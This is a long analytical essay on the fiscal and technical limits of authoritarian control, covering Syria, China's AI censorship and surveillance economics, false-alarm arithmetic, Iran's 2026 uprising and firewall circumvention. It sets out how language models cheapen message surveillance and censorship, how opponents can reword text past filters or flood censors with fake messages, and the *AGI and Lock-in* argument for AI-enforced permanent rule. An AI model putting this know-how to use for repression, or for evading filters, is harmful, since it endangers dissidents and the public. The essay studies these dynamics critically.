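The departure of Assad's allies explains the timing of the army's collapse better than low pay does, since soldiers had been poor for years while the front held. Iranian advisers and allied militias had run much of the army's operational command. Many of the advisers left in the spring of 2024 after Israeli air strikes, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran funds, withdrew most of its fighters in October to fight Israel in Lebanon. Russia still sent aircraft, but no effective ground forces remained to exploit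 their strikes.

Morale mattered as well. New Lines Magazine's *The Disintegration of Assad's Army* estimates that 20,000 to 30,000 rebels defeated at least 60,000 government troops. More than 30,000 young men from Assad's own Alawite minority had avoided military service. Like the Stasi, the regime had the information it needed but could not act on it. A senior officer told the magazine that commanders in Aleppo had known an attack was coming but built no new defences, and that Damascus rejected a proposed amnesty to bring back deserters. Rival generals competed for command, and at Hama some units were ordered to withdraw and others to fight.

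In The New Arab, Alex Simon of the research centre Synaps attributes the collapse more to misery than to corruption, since low-level soldiers often stole out of need. Hunger was part of the reason soldiers saw nothing worth defending, so it is hard to separate money from morale. Even so, a pay rise could not have replaced the missing commanders within a week.

Kabalan (2026), in *The Epochal Collapse*, tests theories of revolution against Syria and concludes that outside events often decide civil wars in divided countries like it. He lists five crises between 2019 and 2024: Israel's regional war, Russia's war in Ukraine, American sanctions, the collapse of Lebanon's banks and covid. The two wars mainly took away Assad's allies, while the other crises mainly took away his money. Kabalan adds that the regime's military and security core had held together for more than a decade before these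 crises wore it down.

The Syrian army probably collapsed because years of poverty had left it unable to fight without its allies, who had recently left. War, sanctions and lost trade had ruined the treasury, while soldiers' pay was tiny. But the war began when the regime attacked protesters in 2011, so Assad's way of keeping control helped destroy the economy that paid for it, and no security budget recorded that cost.

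### Tests and criticisms

*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) reports that Goldstone found his index rose before the English Civil War, and that his method also worked for the French Revolution and for nineteenth-century revolutions in France and Germany. Goldstone already knew the outcome in all these cases. Turchin provided a stronger test in 2010, when he forecast that instability in the United States would grow over the next ten years, and unrest did increase.

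Georgescu (2023), in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, doubts that the American result supports the theory. Turchin and Korotayev had calculated the number and income of the elite from workers' relative wages, without checking either against data. Georgescu replaced these estimates with census figures on rich households. In these figures, elite incomes rose when they should have fallen according to the theory, and the index stayed flat instead of rising sharply after 2010. Wages, debt, distrust and the share of young adults together explained only about 18 percent of the variation in demonstrations. Georgescu also questions debt as a sign of distress, because the cost of American government debt had been falling since 1980 while the debt grew.

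Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, had a similar problem. Their index appears to fit Polish history well, climbing steeply from 1970 and peaking around the fall of communism in 1989, but the same equations imply that 93 percent of Poles belonged to the elite in the 1990s. The result is very sensitive to a parameter for social mobility, which Turchin set at 0.002 in one place and 0.1 in another with little explanation. Stachowiak and Pasek think the equations may actually track accumulated resentment over pay, and they warn that without fundamental revision the theory risks being a just-so story.

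The Qing study relies less on simulation, but Orlandi and colleagues had to use different measures: farmland per head for hardship, top degrees per head for elite competition, and the budget deficit in place of debt and distrust. Their index explains about half the variation in internal wars across 28 decades, and it predicts them best ten years ahead. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant effect.

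However, the index partly measures rebellions that have already begun, because putting down a rebellion increases the deficit. The ten-year lag reduces this problem but does not remove it, because several of the revolts lasted more than a decade. The index also peaked in the 1840s, which fits the timing of the Taiping Rebellion but is about sixty years too early for the end of the dynasty.

Most studies start from a known crisis, such as Chile's 2019 unrest in *Squeezed from the top*, so they cannot show how often high stress passes without a breakdown. Hoyer and colleagues (2025) have begun to address this by studying societies that came under the same pressures but reformed in time.

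Some poor states also endure without much reform. The Qing had almost no reserves between 1644 and 1681, yet they defeated a major revolt that used up 85 percent of the treasury's surplus. The theory can explain this because land and posts were still plentiful, which kept the other two factors low. It explains less well how Assad survived for years with an impoverished population and a bankrupt state. His foreign allies are the obvious reason, but Turchin's formula has no term for them.

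### If AI fills the treasury

AI could relax the fiscal limit even if it did not make policing cheaper, because the economic growth it produced could expand the state's budget to absorb rising control costs. But economic growth does not automatically increase government revenue.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion, with $60 billion going to wages and $40 billion to profits. The state taxes wages at 25 percent and profits at 10 percent, and collects $19 billion. AI then raises output to $120 billion but cuts wages to $40 billion, leaving $80 billion in profits. Revenue falls to $18 billion, although the economy has grown by a fifth. If the ruler can raise the tax on profits to 20 percent, revenue is $26 billion. The outcome depends heavily on whether the firms that earn those profits are within his reach or abroad.

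The same change would make the population poorer relative to the economy. In this example, the number of workers stays the same and relative wages fall by 44 percent, which raises mass mobilisation potential by 80 percent even without population growth. Fiscal distress would have to fall by 44 percent to keep the index unchanged. Georgescu cites research in which automation accounts for 63 percent of the variation in American wage changes between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for only about 11 percent. If AI also replaced lawyers and civil servants, more candidates for elite jobs would be disappointed.

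A ruler who lived mainly on the profits of automated firms would have less to fear from these people. Strikes and tax refusal would do him little harm, just as they do little harm to the ruler of an oil state if the wells keep pumping. If machines also replaced his soldiers, he would have no unpaid troops to desert him. The theory might then be a poor guide, because it assumes that a state needs its people's taxes and service.

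A ruler who drew most of the state's revenue from a few data centres or firms would still depend on the people who ran them, and they could demand a large share. Rivals would also be tempted to seize these sources of revenue. Assad replaced much of what he could no longer get from Syrians with help from Iran, Hezbollah and Russia, but he had no way to make them stay.

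## Fixed and marginal costs of automated surveillance

Assad needed thousands of soldiers and foreign fighters to rule. Surveillance also used to require many people, but machines have been taking over that work for decades. The best argument that AI will stop control from getting costlier builds on this trend. If a machine can watch one more person for almost nothing, a larger and more complex society need not be more expensive to watch.

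### Following a car

Surveillance costs began to fall long before language models. In 2012 the US Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, in which police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) compared the cost of several ways of tracking a suspect's movements, assuming that an FBI agent costs $50 an hour.

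| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars with one agent each | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Hiding a beeper, a small transmitter, in the suspect's car saved less than two-thirds of the cost of following it with five cars, because two agents still had to drive after it. The GPS tracker was about 770 times cheaper than the five cars because nobody had to stay on duty. Two agents spent an hour installing it and another hour removing it, and the police paid a $40 monthly fee.

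Bankston and Soltani wanted courts to treat the expense of older surveillance methods as a form of legal protection. They proposed that a new method should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one.

Their figures leave out equipment and the time agents spend going through the data. If an agent spent ten hours on the GPS records, that would add $500 and bring the total to $740. The cars would still cost about 250 times as much as the tracker, but two-thirds of the tracker's cost would be for the agent's time. Language models can reduce that labor cost by doing much of the reading.

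### A cost equation

The yearly cost of an automated surveillance system is roughly

total cost = F + n(m + f·h)

F is the fixed cost of the system, including upkeep. The system watches n people, at a machine cost of m per person. Each year it flags a share f of them, and h is the human cost of dealing with one flag.

Dividing the total cost by n gives the cost per person, F/n + m + f·h. The first term shrinks as the system covers more people, and the second shrinks as computing gets cheaper. Neither change reduces the third term, the cost of following up on flags. If the system flags 1 percent of people each year and each flag takes $800 of police time, follow-up costs $8 per person a year.

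Because of Baumol's cost disease, h also rises with police wages unless officers get faster at handling each flag. AI therefore ends the rise in cost per person only if it also reduces f·h, either by flagging fewer people or by doing some of the follow-up work.

The equation covers only people the system can track. Even a very low cost per person would not make total control cheap, because human agents would still have to follow anyone who left their phone at home.

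### Reading a million people's messages

Suppose a state wants to read every message a million people send one another in a year. If each person sends 50 messages a day, averaging 20 words each, that makes 18.25 billion messages.

A person who takes five seconds to read a message and works 2,000 hours a year can read 1.44 million messages in that time, so the state needs about 12,700 readers, or one for every 79 people. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study, reports that in a sample of 100 Chinese job advertisements for online content reviewers, the most common salary was between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At the midpoint of $630 a month, each reader would earn $7,560 a year and the total wage bill would be $96 million, excluding the cost of supervisors and offices.

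AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. If 20 words make 30 tokens, and the model's instructions and some earlier messages included for context double the amount of text, the model processes about 1.1 trillion tokens a year. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, including the short verdicts the model writes, this costs $1.1 million, or $1.10 per person. Prices vary widely between models, but even at $10 per million tokens the model would cost about a ninth as much as the human readers.

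The table adds a fixed cost of $3 million a year for the model. It also assumes that the readers or the model flag 1 percent of people, and that police spend 80 hours on each at $10 an hour. In the last row, a content reviewer first spends an hour on each flag and passes only one in ten to the police.

| | Fixed cost | Reading | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | – | $96 million | $8 million | $104 million |
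| Model | $3 million | $1.1 million | $8 million | $12.1 million |
| Model that costs nothing to run | $3 million | $0 | $8 million | $11 million |
| Model that flags 10% of people | $3 million | $1.1 million | $80 million | $84.1 million |
| Model, with reviewers clearing nine flags in ten | $3 million | $1.1 million | $0.8 million | $4.9 million |

Replacing the readers saves about $92 million, but making the model free saves only another $1.1 million. Sorting the flags before they reach the police saves over $7 million. If the model flags a tenth of the population, the state loses most of what it saved by replacing its readers, so the savings depend heavily on how accurate the model is and how rare real opponents are.

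On the same assumptions, reading the messages of all 1.41 billion people in China would take nearly 18 million human readers. They would be paid $135 billion, about two-thirds of what China officially spent on internal security in 2022. The model could read the messages for $1.5 billion, less than 1 percent of that spending. However, 14 million police inquiries a year would cost $11 billion and occupy about 560,000 full-time officers, more than five times Pei's highest estimate for China's specialised political police.

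### Language models in censorship and the courts

China's censors already divide the work in much this way. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of the online censorship and can delete banned material within seconds, while people still judge satire, coded speech and newly sensitive political topics. On Baidu's platform, for example, software sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues, human reviewers settle the borderline cases, and their decisions become training data. The reviewers' wages are part of h, but their work should also reduce f by teaching the software to make fewer mistakes.

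Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to remove most of the remaining need for human reviewers. Models have improved a lot since their study, so this may already be happening. Job advertisements are weak evidence either way, because companies may still be hiring reviewers even if they employ fewer than before.

Chinese law makes internet companies censor their own users, so most of the cost of censorship falls on businesses and never appears in a security budget. The law also creates a market for censorship software. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have developed advanced systems and now sell them to smaller firms, which spreads the fixed cost over many customers.

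Some of China's rules add fixed costs. A 2025 national standard requires companies that offer generative AI to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to manually check at least 4,000 items from each set of training data. The minimum number of test questions is the same for a company with 10,000 users as for one with 100 million.

Automated surveillance costs more per person when the group is small, because the fixed cost of a model is spread over fewer people. DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean poorly, because these languages have so few speakers in China that companies have little reason to invest in them. If a model for one language cost $12 million a year, the cost per person would be about a cent for 1.2 billion Chinese speakers, $1 for 12 million Uyghurs and $7 for 1.7 million ethnic Koreans.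 The state pays because it distrusts some of these groups. A government-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in all four languages, partly to monitor public opinion, and companies still advertise for reviewers who can read Uyghur and Tibetan.

AI can also shorten the work that follows a flag. In April 2025 Anhui province introduced a system for cases such as theft and dangerous driving that reportedly cut prosecutors' review time by 50 to 70 percent. That saving applies only to paperwork. If 20 of the 80 hours in the example above were spent reviewing files, a 60 percent cut would save 12 hours, and the police would still need 60 hours for interviews, searches and arrests.

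Some of the time saved may come from less careful work. Shanghai prosecutors who want to drop a case against the advice of their AI system must explain why and fill in an approval form. Agreeing with the system is less work, which can discourage prosecutors from examining cases properly. This would reduce h and save the state money, but it would also lead the state to punish more innocent people.

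### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI purchases reduce unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events extracted from the news by software. They then searched nearly 3 million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security bodies. One of these, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

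Police bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest. The places that bought the most had often had the most unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look useless or even harmful.

To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. A statistical procedure chose the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when unrest also occurred elsewhere in China. The researchers then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

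Favourable weather that would normally add eight incidents of unrest in a prefecture added only about six where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation (a measure of how much prefectures typically differ) larger. Where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect of the weather fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that collecting images was of little use until software could analyse them.

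AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought made no clear difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run or more modern local governments. But the estimate is imprecise, and the reduction in the basic comparison could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. Only a quarter of the events were protests, although the results were similar for each type of event. In average weather, prefectures that had bought more AI and cameras together had more unrest. This may be because troubled places bought more of both, but it means the study shows more clearly that AI dampens surges in unrest than that it lowers unrest overall.

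Police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits the cost equation, since software replaces some of the watching but somebody still has to deal with what it finds. The study compares recruitment and purchases but not total spending, so it does not show that control became cheaper. A department can hire fewer officers while spending more on equipment, and Xu found that an earlier generation of police databases raised county security budgets.

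### The case for permanent control

If surveillance gets cheap enough, a regime might be able to keep control forever. Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan thinks only a small fraction of this brutality was necessary to stay in power, and the rest was meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants of the state. If he is right, the enormous security services of Stalin and Mao are a poor guide to the cost of control, because a ruler who only wanted to stay in power could do so with much smaller ones.

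The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and in a 2005 Econlib post Caplan notes that the Soviet Union and China both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan lists better surveillance, ways of engineering people's behaviour, longer-lived leaders and a world government among the things that could help a future regime last. In a 2008 Econlib post, he estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and he made the estimate long before modern language models.

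Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a human can, could solve the problem of succession in a different way. Computers could store a detailed record of a regime's aims, or a complete AI system that holds those aims, and use backup copies to correct errors. Other AI systems could apply the aims to new situations, do the work of officials and soldiers, and check one another. None of these systems would age or need to hand over to a less committed successor. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or longer if it also had no powerful rival.

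This would turn h in the cost equation into another machine cost. If machines could handle each flag for $1 instead of $800, watching the million people in the earlier example would cost $4.1 million a year, almost three-quarters of it fixed. Even if the system flagged everyone, the total would rise only to $5.1 million. False alarms would no longer strain the budget, though they would still harm the people wrongly flagged.

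This is the one case in which AI would clearly end the rising cost of control. It depends on two conditions that no government meets in 2026. The machines must keep pursuing the aims the regime gave them, which developers can't yet guarantee even for far shorter periods, and the regime must face no outside power strong enough to overthrow it. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a good case that permanent control is physically possible, but that is little guide to how likely it is or how much a regime would have to spend to achieve it.

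### More surveillance at lower prices

Governments may respond to cheaper surveillance by buying more of it. Bankston and Soltani quote the American judge Richard Posner, who warned in 2007 that GPS could allow "wholesale surveillance" without another 10 million police officers to follow every car.

Suppose a state pays $10 a year per person for software that reads messages, and monitors 100,000 suspects for $1 million. If the price falls to $1 and the state extends the system to a million people, the software still costs $1 million. But if the system flags 1 percent of people in both cases and police spend $800 following up each flag, the cost of follow-up rises from $800,000 to $8 million. Leaving out fixed costs, the total bill grows fivefold, from $1.8 million to $9 million.

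The cost of control per person has halved, from $18 to $9. The total cost may also rise less in practice, because police would have started with the most suspicious people, so the software should flag a smaller share of the other 900,000. If it flagged only 0.2 percent of them, total follow-up would cost about $2.2 million. A government can also cap the number of inquiries, but it would then collect some warnings that nobody acted on.

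### Buying instead of building

A small country can avoid the high fixed costs of developing AI surveillance by buying a system from abroad. Suppose a system costs $900 million a year to develop. That comes to 64 cents for each person in China, but $180 a head in a country of 5 million. If a Chinese company sells the finished system for $3 a head, the small country pays only $15 million.

China is the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and its police have helped create this industry. Beraja and colleagues found that a company's first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest was followed by almost 50 percent more new software within two years, including products for commercial customers. Such a contract also roughly tripled the likelihood that the company would start exporting. Foreign governments can therefore buy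 products whose development Chinese police partly funded. In Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), Ryan warns that exports of China's censorship and monitoring tools have consequences far beyond its borders.

Exports can make even small languages worth the investment. Almost 2 million people speak Kazakh in China, but 13 million speak it in Kazakhstan. The laboratory at Minzu University says its work on monitoring public opinion is also meant for countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes.

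A small state that buys its surveillance system still has to pay its own police to follow up on what it flags. It also depends on a foreign supplier that could raise prices, stop sending updates or keep a copy of the data. Exports therefore make control cheaper for many more governments without giving them the independence that permanent control would require. They also leave the world with many separate regimes rather than the single dominant power that *AGI and Lock-in* describes.

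### Cheaper tools for opponents

The same fall in prices helps the regime's opponents. A banned group can use a language model to translate its leaflets, reword them to get past filters, or find security flaws in its own software. It can also create work for the censors by generating fake messages. At an assumed price of $5 per million output tokens, a million messages of 30 tokens each would cost $150. If human reviewers on the wages above spent a minute on each message, checking them all would cost the state $63,000.

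A censor could use a second model to group near-identical fake messages instead of checking them all by hand. This would cost about as much as writing the messages did, and the state could then suspend the accounts that sent them. Opponents also need accounts, which are hard to get where people have to register under their real names. The fake messages therefore raise the cost of control only if they are varied enough to avoid automated detection and seem to come from enough different people.

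The state keeps an advantage over its opponents even when both have cheap tools. It can demand records from phone companies and connect its models to street cameras, while its opponents have to guess what the police already know. Opponents also risk more when they make a mistake, because they can go to prison for it, whereas the police lose a few hours of work.

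## False alarms, adaptation and distorted data

Police who follow up a false alarm lose a few hours, but the innocent person they question may lose a job or go to prison. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such mistakes limit what AI can do for a dictator, a problem they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the police act. If the threshold is lowered, the police catch more real opponents but also punish more innocent people.

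### Ten threats in a million

In one of their examples, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it flags 99 percent of the threats and clears 99 percent of everyone else, it catches 9.9 of the ten on average but also flags about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. This happens because the base rate, the share of people who are threats, is so low. With about 100,000 innocent people for every threat, even a 1 percent error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

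The table shows what happens when the police move the threshold of this system, assuming that the scores of both groups follow bell curves.

| Innocent people flagged | Threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged per threat caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 106 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Cutting false alarms from 10,000 to 100 means missing fewer than two additional threats. A regime that only wants to survive might accept those misses, but one that wants total control could not. Real scores probably separate threats from other people less clearly, since a lawyer who defends dissidents may look as suspicious as any plotter.

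False alarms can also create opponents. In *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, an interview with Gultasli, Anastasopoulos argues that people may become threats because the system wrongly labelled them as threats. If the police punished all 10,000 innocent people and one in 1,000 turned against the regime as a result, the regime would gain 10 opponents, as many as it caught.

However, police don't have to punish everyone they flag. They can check someone's phone records and close the case, and the person may never find out. False alarms handled this way raise the follow-up term in the cost equation but cause little resentment. The dilemma is much worse for a regime that acts on flags automatically.

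### Second opinions

Suppose a second check is also 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent of the first's. It would flag only about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and still flag 9.8 of the ten threats. A third such check would leave about one innocent person flagged. Since AI review is cheap, a state could run many such checks and nearly eliminate false alarms.

Different checks often make the same errors because they use the same evidence. If the lawyer phones dissidents, uses encrypted apps and meets foreign journalists, several models may all wrongly flag her as an organiser. Models also learn from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer.

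*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the false alarms of two surveillance checks had a correlation of 0.77, the second check would leave about 7,700 innocent people under suspicion, compared with about 2,100 at a correlation of 0.2 and 100 if the false alarms were independent. Forecasting is a different task from spotting dissidents, so these figures only illustrate how correlated errors make a second check less useful.

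Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

A reviewer who checks new evidence, such as bank records or an interview, is less likely to repeat the first mistake. AI can do some of this with little labor if the state already holds the records, but interviews and searches still take police time. Police can also raise the base rate by screening a smaller, higher-risk group. If eight of the ten threats are among 10,000 acquaintances of known activists, screening only that group produces about 100 false alarms but misses the other two threats.

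### Changing behaviour

Predictions also lose accuracy because people react to them. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If police treat membership of a chat group as a warning sign, organisers leave the group. If six of the ten real threats leave, the system loses most of its correct flags, while harmless members who see no reason to hide keep setting off false alarms. The state then has to find a new signal and retrain the model.

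Some ways of evading surveillance are simple. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Russia tried make-up designed to confuse facial recognition. But the Moscow metro's cameras identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019. He won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023.

In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Law (2026) argues that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read, but his own example shows how quickly censors can respond. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the subject surged briefly on Chinese social media before the authorities suppressed it, and a WeChat user reported that a joke about immortality he sent privately to a colleague never arrived.

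Adaptation has drawbacks for opponents too. Plotters who leave their phones at home are harder to track, but they can't summon 10,000 people to a square that evening. In Truex's interview, the political scientist Molly Roberts describes the contest as a cat and mouse game. There is no general reason to expect either side to keep winning.

### Data from frightened people

Even a model that keeps up with changing behaviour may be trained on misleading data. One reason is the dictator's dilemma, in which frightened people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this concealment "preference falsification". Officials also distort the data, because they have reason to suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and to inflate them when asked for vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may overstate how well it works.

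Censorship also distorts the data by removing examples of the speech that censors want to detect. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained the same kind of language software on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The two resulting models associated very different adjectives with subjects such as democracy, freedom and collective action. Programs built on the model trained on censored text could therefore misread political writing.

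Eddie Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* tested how repression affects AI censorship. According to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Yang started by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as repression increased, especially in political crises. Roberts explains that in a crisis people suddenly say things they used to keep to themselves, so the model has few similar examples to learn from.

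In Yang's simulations, adding more censored data barely improved the model, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Law is more skeptical of foreign data because Chinese speakers abroad use different slang and allusions. He reports that it did not make up for the bias in academic simulations. Both accounts can be right if foreign data solves only part of the problem.

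Yang's results are good evidence that repression can damage its own tools. They are weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which are trained on text from around the world and can often work out an unfamiliar phrase from its context. A platform can also keep the posts it deletes and train on them. It has no copy of the posts that people were afraid to write, so self-censorship is probably harder to fix than deletion.

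### China's health codes

During the pandemic, China's health codes labelled each person green, yellow or red, and a change of colour could automatically bar someone from travelling, entering public places or even leaving home. The authorities wanted to miss as few infections as possible, so the system put many healthy people into quarantine.

Public anger grew over 2022. In October, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacked the country's "dictator". In November, protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which had no forbidden words for censors to find. After the government eased its restrictions on 7 December, officials who had spoken of a people's war against the virus stressed that the latest variant was weaker. Meanwhile, the authorities detained or pressured some of the protesters.

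Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for a regime tightening control until it provokes a backlash and then abruptly loosening it. The health codes fit this description only in part, because lockdowns confined people whether or not their codes were correct, and the economy was also under strain. Officials in Henan reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop a protest. This was misuse rather than a prediction error, so a more accurate model would not have prevented it.

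The case is better evidence about prevention than about punishment. Surveillance and censorship did not stop the protests from forming, but the authorities could still find some of the participants afterwards. The party gave up a hated policy and stayed in power without mass killing.

### Iran's cameras and the January uprising

Iran's dress-code cameras had a different weakness. They looked for women without a headscarf, and after the 2022 protests a great many women went without one. Suppose 200,000 women in a million go bareheaded and the cameras are 99 percent accurate. They would correctly flag 198,000 women and wrongly flag 8,000, so 96 percent of the flags would be right. To act on every flag, the state would have to punish about a fifth of all women.

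The government also used an app called Nazer to help monitor women who defied the dress code, according to NE Herald's *UN says Iran using Nazer app, tech to monitor women*. In October 2025, UN News (2025) reported that the authorities had closed businesses that served such women and that the morality police were back on patrol. Officers were evidently still needed despite the cameras, and many women continued to defy the rules.

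The uprising of January 2026 grew out of protests that began on 28 December over an economic crisis. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet and telephones. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint", according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). Witnesses saw them fire on crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns.

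Nobody has established how many people they killed. In *Situation of human rights in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the UN special rapporteur Sato (2026) compares an official figure of 3,117 deaths with a conservative count of 7,015 confirmed deaths and another 11,744 under review. Other figures sent to her were in the tens of thousands. A UN mission later found that the killings took place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

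The uprising is weak evidence about whether surveillance can predict unrest, because cameras that detect bare heads cannot forecast a revolt over prices, and officials may have had warnings from other sources. Sato reports, however, that the protesters came from across Iranian society, and that many people who contacted her had no history of dissent. A model trained on known activists would probably have missed people like them.

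The evidence about force is much clearer. Iran's government survived the protests because its security forces were willing to kill thousands of people, whereas the forces in Leipzig in 1989 let the marchers pass. Better prediction might have let Iran's rulers arrest organisers earlier and kill fewer people, but it could not have replaced the willingness to kill once millions were on the streets. AI may matter more in smaller disturbances. Beraja and colleagues found that facial recognition dampened surges of unrest in China, which suggests that such systems can be useful despite prediction errors.

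### If errors fell a hundredfold

The arithmetic of rare events depends partly on the error rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of processing power can change that arithmetic. The table compares their 99 percent system with one that produces a hundredth as many false alarms and missed threats. The figures are based on ten threats per million people, China's population of 1.41 billion, and 80 hours of police work for each flag.

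| | 99% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged per million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.1% | 9% |
| Innocent people flagged in China | 14.1 million | 141,000 |
| Real threats missed in China | 141 | about 1 |
| Full-time officers needed for follow-up | about 560,000 | about 6,200 |

Most flags would still be wrong, but China would need only a small part of its specialised political police to follow them all up. The ruler would still have to trade off false alarms against missed threats, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, but either would burden him far less. So false alarms alone don't guarantee that total control will stay too expensive.

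The improvement would be smaller if the system judged people every day instead of once a year. At 100 false alarms per million people a day, it would produce 36,500 a year, although many would probably concern the same people.

Accuracy also probably cannot rise that far for the most important predictions. A model can learn to recognise a face or a coded phrase almost perfectly, but whether someone joins a revolt may depend on what the neighbours do that evening. Two people with identical records can make different choices, and neither may know beforehand what they will do. Faster computers alone would not reduce this uncertainty, though more data could.

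A regime would also struggle to measure its system's accuracy. The regime never learns about missed plots that stay hidden, and if the police torture an innocent man into confessing, they record his arrest as a success. A model could score 99.99 percent against such records by reproducing the mistakes of the police.

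## The contest between censorship and circumvention

Censors are more likely than police to learn of their mistakes, because the owners of a wrongly blocked website soon complain. Banks, shops and airlines use the same networks as dissidents, so these mistakes visibly damage the economy. Circumvention tools, mainly virtual private networks (VPNs) and similar proxies, carry a user's traffic through a server abroad that the filter does not yet block. Their developers take advantage of the damage caused by mistaken blocking, as each side tries to make the other's next move too burdensome.

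### Filters and disguises

The cheapest way to block a site is for telecoms operators to refuse to carry traffic to its server's numerical address. A filter can also return a false answer when someone's computer looks up the site's name. Both methods are crude, because many sites can share one address and a banned site can move to a new one.

Deep packet inspection, a more expensive method, examines the traffic itself. Encryption hides a message's contents, but the pattern of the traffic may still reveal which application sent it. The operator needs special equipment, and more of it as traffic grows.

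If inspection suggests that a server is a proxy, the censor can probe it by contacting it and checking whether it responds like one. *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (Wu, Sippe and colleagues, 2023) traces such probes by the Great Firewall, China's national filter, back to 2011. The additional evidence from a probe helps the censor block fewer harmless servers by mistake.

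Circumvention developers counter each method by moving their servers to new addresses, encrypting the traffic and programming the servers to reveal nothing when a stranger probes them. They also disguise the traffic. Some tools imitate permitted traffic, such as ordinary secure web browsing, but any small difference can expose them. Others encrypt every byte so that the traffic looks random. This is simpler, but little other traffic looks completely random, so the randomness itself can expose them.

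### The price of a small error rate

The censor's main limit is overblocking, or blocking ordinary connections by mistake. Suppose people in a country open 100 billion connections a day, 100 million of them to circumvention tools. A filter flags all 100 million but also wrongly flags 0.6 percent of ordinary connections, and one in every 1,000 of those errors costs a business a $5 sale.

| | Ordinary connections broken per day | Circumvention connections blocked per day | Lost sales per year |
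|---|---|---|---|
| Filter checks everything | 599 million | 100 million | $1.1 billion |
| Filter checks about a quarter of the traffic to selected hosting companies | 3.2 million | 21 million | $5.8 million |
| Filter checks everything with a tenth of the error rate | 60 million | 100 million | $109 million |

In the first row, six out of seven blocked connections are harmless, because circumvention is much rarer than ordinary traffic. The second row assumes that the selected companies receive 2 percent of ordinary traffic but 80 percent of circumvention traffic. The censor then avoids more than 99 percent of the damage but directly blocks only about a fifth of the circumvention. The third row assumes a more accurate filter, which lets the censor block all the circumvention while doing a tenth of the original damage.

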